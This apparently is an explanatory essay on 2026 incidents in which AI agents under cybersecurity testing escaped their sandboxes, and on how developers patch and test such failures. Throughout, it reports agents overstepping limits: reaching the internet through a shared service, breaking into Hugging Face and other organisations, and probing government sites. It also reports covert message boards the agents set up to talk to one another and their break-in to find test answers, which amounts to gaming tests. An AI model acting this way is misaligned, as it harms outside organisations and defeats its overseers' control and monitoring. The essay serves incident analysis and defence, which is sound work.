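OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well models could exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared service that was connected to the internet. Since May, agents had misused this service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July 2026. The security team then closed a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also deleted the messages. On 8 July,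 the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuild, agents regained internet access through another weakness in the same service and set up a new message board.

The new route was both a fix bypass and a same-cause variant, because it used the same connected service. No person had looked for it. However, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, so they had not tried to fix it. Another team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the warning did not reach the response leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

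Over the following days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find solutions to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Closing one route did not stop the agents from trying to solve tasks they could not solve properly. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. If a patch blocks something that would help a model finish its task, developers should test the patch as if an attacker were trying to get around it.

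### Learning from use

Some developers accept that no test will reveal every failure, so they rely on learning from use. They release a system to a few people, watch it closely, pause when something goes wrong and improve it before giving more people access. OpenAI did this with its long-task model. It turned the observed failures into tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. After several weeks of renewed internal use, it had seen no serious circumvention.

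OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) explained a day later that it had left the new safeguards off to measure what the models could do, so the break-in does not prove that the safeguards failed. It does show that what the company had learned from one use of its models did not protect another use.

Supporters of this approach can point to aviation, where crash investigations have made later flights safer, but crashes are hard to overlook, and the failures of AI agents often went unnoticed. Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports an official advisory of 15 October about break-ins at Indian organisations. None of the victims had detected the agents, and the agency learned of the incidents from the AI developers. Some organisations were attacked again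 within days because they had not fully repaired the weaknesses.

### The disclosures of 2026

OpenAI's announcement in July led to a series of similar disclosures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model had entered the systems of real organisations, three in all. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that provided the test environment.

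The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but reasoned that it was not, and the malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

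Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes similar incidents with models from Meta and Google, also in tests with Irregular. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, dates Meta's disclosure to the first full week of August. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had left the permitted area in tests by Irregular and by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

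OpenAI made two further disclosures in September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers incidents from the summer in which agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI and the agencies said the agents obtained no non-public information. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), from the Press Trust of India, describes an incident during training on 20 September.

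| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | How it came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic |
| A Gemini model entered three companies' systems | May | Later in 2026 | Google reported it | Tom's Guide |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents after an internal alert | OpenAI |
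| An OpenAI model exploited a real website in a test by Irregular | By 29 July | 4 August | Irregular informed OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Models from OpenAI and another developer left the permitted area in a UK government test | 25 to 28 July | By 4 August | The institute's monitoring showed unusual data transfers | OpenAI |
| A Meta model changed another company's internal systems | By early August | Early August | A news site reported it and Meta confirmed it | Tom's Guide |
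| OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions on US government sites | Summer | 25 September | OpenAI disclosed it while reviewing the incidents | Los Angeles Times |
| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | By 27 September | An alert reached a human reviewer | Business Standard |

### More failures or more looking

The incidents at Anthropic and Google began before anyone had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the cluster of announcements does not mean that the failures began in July. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. OpenAI's count also rose as its review continued. By 25 September it had notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have affected them. Including notices sent through the next day, the total exceeded 100.

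Incidents may have become more common even though people are also looking for them more. Anthropic began tests of this kind in February 2025, yet its earliest known incidents date from April 2026. This would suggest that the problem is recent if the review covered many runs from 2025, but Anthropic does not say how the runs were spread over time. OpenAI has better evidence of an increase within one training run. When it examined the run afterwards with its monitors, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more frequent as training progressed, which a change in public attention cannot explain.

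The number of developers involved also overstates the number of separate causes, because part of the apparent pattern comes from one company's testing set-up. After the first two disclosures, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Two more developers later disclosed incidents, but all four had incidents in tests with the same company, Irregular. In at least two of these incidents, at Anthropic and OpenAI, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents that other developers had in the same testing environment.

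Correcting Irregular's set-up removes the open internet connection but not the models' tendency to attack whatever they found through it. In the UK government's test, the internet connection was intentional, and the instructions identified the networks that the models were allowed to attack. The institute still counted 19 events outside the permitted area, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It suggested that the instructions may have contributed, because they did not explain how the models could use the open internet.

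### September, after the summer's repairs

OpenAI introduced much stricter controls after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, it required monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models used tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false. OpenAI also reported that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so this result mainly shows that they work on the case OpenAI already knew about.

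On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was wrong. Training already correctly penalised this behaviour, but the agent did it anyway, which is evidence against relying only on a corrected reward.

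Monitoring produced an alert, and the incident was far less serious than the one in July, when agents had regained internet access 11 days before an alert exposed them. But the run did not stop automatically, and the staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models, added blocks at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

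The September incident is one case, but it follows the pattern of the hardware bursts. The repairs probably made a similar incident less damaging, but another way of reaching the internet remained open.

### What 60 successful tests can show

Suppose a developer tests a patch on 60 variants and the failure never occurs. If the patched system failed on a share p of such variants, it would pass 60 independent tests with probability (1 − p)^60. For p = 4.9%, this probability is 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer would need 299 variants without a failure.

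This limit applies only to variants drawn in the same way as the 60. If a language model wrote all of them by rephrasing the original case, the developer learns little about cases in another language or with another tool. The tests must also be independent. If the 60 variants are ten versions each of six ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the developer has only six independent tests and the limit rises to 39%.

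A low failure rate may also be too high for a system that runs very often. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. A random sample of 60 of those runs would have had only about a 1 in 400 chance of including a break-in.

### What to do after a first find

A developer can learn more from a first failure by taking several further steps, each of which answers a different question:

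1. **Search old records for the same failure.** Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting its review. Such a search can show when the failure began and how often it occurred, but it misses anything the records do not contain.
2. **Change the conditions one at a time.** OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. The result identifies a useful protection, but because OpenAI changed both together, it does not show which one mattered.
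3. **Ask people who did not design the patch to write variants.** They should vary the subject, the format and the available tools. If the patch passes, the developer can put a limit on the failure rate for variants of those kinds.
4. **Try to defeat the patch.** Human testers, automated search and the patched model itself should all have time to adapt. A successful attempt reveals a gap, and the effort it took gives a rough idea of how hard the next one will be to find. If nobody succeeds, that shows only that these searchers did not find a way.
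5. **Remove something that every known case needed.** If the agents only need software packages, for example, the developer can supply stored copies and disconnect the service from the internet. Engineers can check directly that this connection is gone, whatever the model does, but they also have to check every other connection.
6. **Rehearse the response.** Staff can trigger a harmless violation and measure how long it takes until the run stops. A rehearsal under the same conditions might have revealed before 20 September that the automatic stop did not work.
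7. **Inform others who use the same component.** If they find the same failure, the cause probably lies in what they share. If they do not, the developer has reason to look more closely at its own model or set-up.
8. **Repeat the tests on each new model.** A failure that returns shows that the patch depended on the old model. If it does not return, the developer still needs new variants, because the new model may be able to use routes that the old one could not.
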